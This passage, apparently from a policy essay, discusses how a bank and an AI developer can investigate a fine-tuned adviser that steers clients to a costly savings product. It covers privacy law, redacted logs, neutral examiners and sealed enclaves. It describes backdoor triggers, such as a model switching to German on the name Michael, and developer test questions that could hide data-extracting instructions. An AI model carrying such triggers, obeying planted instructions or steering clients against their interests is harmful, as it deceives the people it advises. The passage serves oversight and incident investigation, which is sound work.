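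Stricter rules apply to facts about a person's health, religion, politics or union membership. Legitimate interests are not enough for these, and the bank needs a further ground such as explicit consent or the defence of a legal claim. If a client says she is cashing in her savings to pay for cancer treatment, the bank would normally have to remove that health information from the log.

The two companies must also agree on their roles. A developer that only follows the bank's written instructions is a "processor", and the bank remains responsible. But this developer also wants to repair its base model and warn other customers. Because those are its own purposes, it would probably become a "controller" with its own duties to the bank's clients. If its engineers are outside Europe, the bank needs a lawful way to transfer the data, such as an EU decision that the other country protects personal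 data adequately, or standard contract clauses that clients can enforce. This applies even if the files stay on a server in Frankfurt, because European regulators treat viewing them from outside Europe as a transfer.

Replacing the names with codes might help, but the data could still count as personal. In January 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, adopted guidelines saying that coded data remains personal if someone could use additional information to link it to a person (Europrivacy's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines* (2025)). In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice took the more flexible view that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable way to identify anyone. The developer might be such a recipient, but the bank would not, because it keeps the key to the codes.

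EU governments want to write something similar into the GDPR. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) describes the wording under discussion in September, and the governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October. The change would also confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests when they develop and operate AI. None of this is law yet, and Cornelißen (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its position only in February 2027. Even if adopted, the change would make it easier for the bank to share its logs but would not require it to.

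American privacy law varies by industry. For banks, the main federal statute is the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. It generally requires a bank to notify individual clients, and let them opt out, before it gives their private financial information to an unaffiliated company. The exceptions include sharing information with companies that perform services for the bank, and sharing it to prevent fraud or resolve clients' disputes. A developer that the bank hires to diagnose its adviser could probably use the exception for service providers. But the Act limits what recipients may do with the information, so the developer would need to be careful about using it to repair other banks' models.

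Safety can therefore justify sharing some records under either law. The argument is strongest when people are in danger and the records are likely to show why. A European hospital whose model had suggested lethal doses could argue that sharing was necessary to save lives, though it would need a separate legal ground for sharing health data. The argument fails if the developer has only a vague suspicion, could answer the question with fewer records, or also wants the data for something else.

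### Ways to investigate without taking the records

The table compares five methods that expose less than handing everything over.

| Method | Causes it could find at the bank | Causes it could miss | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank runs the developer's tests | Base model, fine-tuning, documents or settings | An injected prompt in a conversation nobody replays; a trigger that no test contains | The bank |
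| Redacted or sampled logs | Injected prompts, wrong documents, changed settings | Anything in the words the bank removed or the conversations it left out | The bank to choose fairly; the developer not to identify clients |
| Supervised visit | Nearly anything in the bank's files, perhaps including a hidden trigger | The origin of a base-model fault, if the training records stay at the developer | The visitors |
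| Neutral examiner | Any of the causes, if both companies open their records | Whatever is beyond the examiner's skill | The examiner |
| Sealed environment | Whatever someone can write a program to check | Oddities that only a human reader would notice | The chip maker, the host and whoever checks the code |

If the bank runs the tests, the developer sends a program and the bank reads it, runs it and returns the results. The bank should check every test question, since one could be a hidden instruction like the one in Zhang and Sun's experiment. It should also withhold the word probabilities from the developer, because Brzozowski's method depends on them, but it can still use them itself. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a way to compare a fine-tuned model with its base model across many texts and list the words that fine-tuning promoted most. If the expensive product's name were near the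 top of the list, the bank would have a good clue, and it could tell the developer without sending any conversations.

Outsiders have already studied private data in much this way. The AI research group EleutherAI kept a language model's training data on its own systems while its partner OpenMined supplied software for running safety checks on it, according to EleutherAI's *third party evals*. In 2023, outside researchers studied which videos the French platform Dailymotion had shown people, without seeing the data itself (*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025)).

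To prepare redacted logs, the bank selects the bad conversations and some good ones, replaces names and account numbers, and has a second person check the result. Redaction may remove the cause of the fault. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the model answered in German only when the prompt contained the name Michael. If the bank had replaced every Michael with "Client 17", the developer would not have found the trigger. The bank can guard against this by rerunning each redacted conversation before sending it. If the model no longer steers the client, something in the removed words matters, and the bank can restore them one at a time on its own machines until the steering returns.

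A few people on each side should still be able to read the unredacted versions, because someone has to check that the redaction hasn't changed the meaning. AISI and Anthropic arranged this kind of access for the Mythos 5 transcripts.

On a supervised visit, the developer's engineers work at the bank, on a computer with no internet connection, and take away only notes that the bank has read. The federal court in Northern California has a similar model order for patent cases, under which one company's experts inspect a rival's source code on a secured computer in a locked room. A visit would let the engineers examine the weights, which may be the only way to find some triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that a trigger can be read from the weights without running the model. In an earlier competition, one method that did run the model found only about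 16% of triggers, roughly as many as random guessing. The bank's main worry would be that the engineers might remember confidential information after they leave.

A neutral examiner avoids that problem because nobody from the developer sees the bank's records. The examiner gets the logs and fine-tuned weights from the bank and the training records from the developer, and tells both only what caused the fault. The examiner is the only human reader in the table who could trace a fault from a client's conversation back to the base model's training. AISI promised to let METR review its transcripts in a similar role. Good examiners may be hard to find, and one who depends on developers for most of their work may hesitate to blame them.

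### How a sealed environment works

A sealed environment, or secure enclave, lets two parties combine their secrets on a computer that neither can see inside. The chip encrypts everything in its memory. As with remote attestation, it also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, so both sides can check the software before they send anything.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. One side starts the enclave but gains no special power over it except to switch it off. Both sides check the fingerprint, upload their files and review each other's code. Either side can hide secret parts of its code, provided software confirms that those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out. The enclave runs the analysis only after both sides agree, then releases the result to whoever they chose.

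In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial in which Google put its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model into an enclave with secret safety questions. The questions came from MLCommons, an industry group, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Google couldn't see the questions, and the testers couldn't see the model's weights. A 2024 pilot had used only GPT-2, a small and outdated model, and five rows of test data.

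The arrangement still relied on a good deal of trust. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite using open components, so the testers couldn't inspect all of it. Google's services also signed and checked the fingerprint, and the enclave ran on Google's cloud. The non-profit AVERI, which handled the MLCommons questions, knew about the code problem and accepted it. Trask and colleagues say that the legal agreements and code review are now the slowest part, since the computing overhead is less than 5%. It would therefore help a bank to set up the agreements before anything goes wrong.

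Model size is another limit, because the trial used one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes 140 gigabytes, so it would need at least two such chips or compression.

The biggest benefit of an enclave for the bank may be proof that the tests ran on the model file whose hash the bank had registered months earlier. But the results can still leak secrets. A program that returned whole answers might reveal a client's name, so the bank should approve the form of the results as well as the code.

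### Should the bank be able to refuse?

The bank's best argument is that it can stop the harm to its clients immediately by shutting off the adviser, but it can't take back a leaked conversation. Clients meant their conversations for the bank and may never have heard of the developer. If they learn that outsiders might read what they say, some will say less and get worse advice. The bank can also argue that it shouldn't trust the developer, whose product may have failed and which would gain from blaming the fine-tuning. Zhang and Sun's experiment shows that even the developer's test questions could be a way of taking data.

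But the bank has a financial reason of its own not to look too hard for the cause, because it probably earns more from the savings product with high charges. The savers who lost money didn't negotiate the licence and can't tell whether the bank has searched honestly. The privacy at stake is theirs, and many would surely rather have an examiner read their conversations than never find out why they got bad advice, so it would be perverse for the bank to cite their privacy as a reason to keep the explanation from them.

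People at other banks have even less say. Suppose 50 banks use the same base model, each holds a million conversations a year, and a fault in the base model steers one client in 10,000. If each of those 5,000 savers loses $2,000, the total loss is $10 million a year. If one bank could reveal the fault by rerunning 50 conversations on its own machines, its refusal would be very hard to defend.

So the bank has good grounds for refusing to send raw logs or weights, but not for refusing to help at all. The least intrusive methods expose almost nothing about its clients and could show whether the base model is at fault, which is what matters most to everyone else.

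### A rule that begins with the mildest method

Ezell and colleagues suggest something similar for incident reports. Organisations would include redacted logs at first, keep fuller ones for investigators who ask, and allow deeper access to the model if the incident is severe enough. The illustrative contract clause follows a similar order, and the rule in the table extends the idea to all customers, whatever they have signed.

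| Step | What the customer does | When the investigation goes further |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preserves the evidence and runs the developer's tests | The tests don't explain the fault, or the customer doesn't run them in time |
| 2 | Provides redacted logs of the bad conversations and some normal ones | The cause is still unknown and more people could be harmed |
| 3 | Lets a neutral examiner, or a program in a sealed environment, use the full logs and the weights | The examiner needs knowledge that only the developer has |
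| 4 | Lets named engineers from the developer work under the examiner's supervision | |

Where an investigation starts and how far it goes would depend on how severe the fault is. If a shop's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, step 1 is enough. If a hospital's model may have killed someone, the investigation should begin at step 3, because more people could die while investigators wait for milder methods to fail. The bank's case falls in between. As in the contract example, the investigation would start with the tests and go on to redacted logs only if the base model also steered clients, since other banks' clients would then be in danger.

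One objection is that nobody knows how severe a fault is until someone has investigated it. A few complaints about savings advice could be the full extent of the harm or the first sign of thousands of cases. The rule would have to rely on the harm that early evidence makes plausible, and allow that assessment to be revised. Developers would be tempted to exaggerate the harm and customers to play it down, so neither should make the assessment.

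The rule could also be slow. If each of the first three steps took a week, and the model steered clients in 1% of a million conversations a year, it would steer about 575 more savers before the examiner finished. The customer should therefore have to suspend the model, or at least have people check its recommendations, during the investigation. That would be easy for a bank with human advisers, but a small company that has replaced its staff with the model might have to close.

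Deciding when a mild method has failed is harder. If the tests find nothing, the model may be fine, or the tests may have missed a trigger. Moving to the next step after every clean result would let a developer with a weak suspicion eventually get access to the weights, but always stopping after a clean result would leave the most deeply hidden faults undetected. A reasonable compromise is to continue only if there is some evidence of the fault apart from the tests, such as a logged conversation in which the model clearly steered a client.

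Privacy advocates could fairly object that, under this rule, harm to some people determines who reads the conversations of others. At step 3, the examiner would need ordinary conversations for comparison, including those of clients whom the model had treated well. A sealed environment would reduce that intrusion because a program could compare the conversations without anyone reading them. But if the program missed something and the examiner had to open the files, those clients would lose some privacy to help people they had never met.
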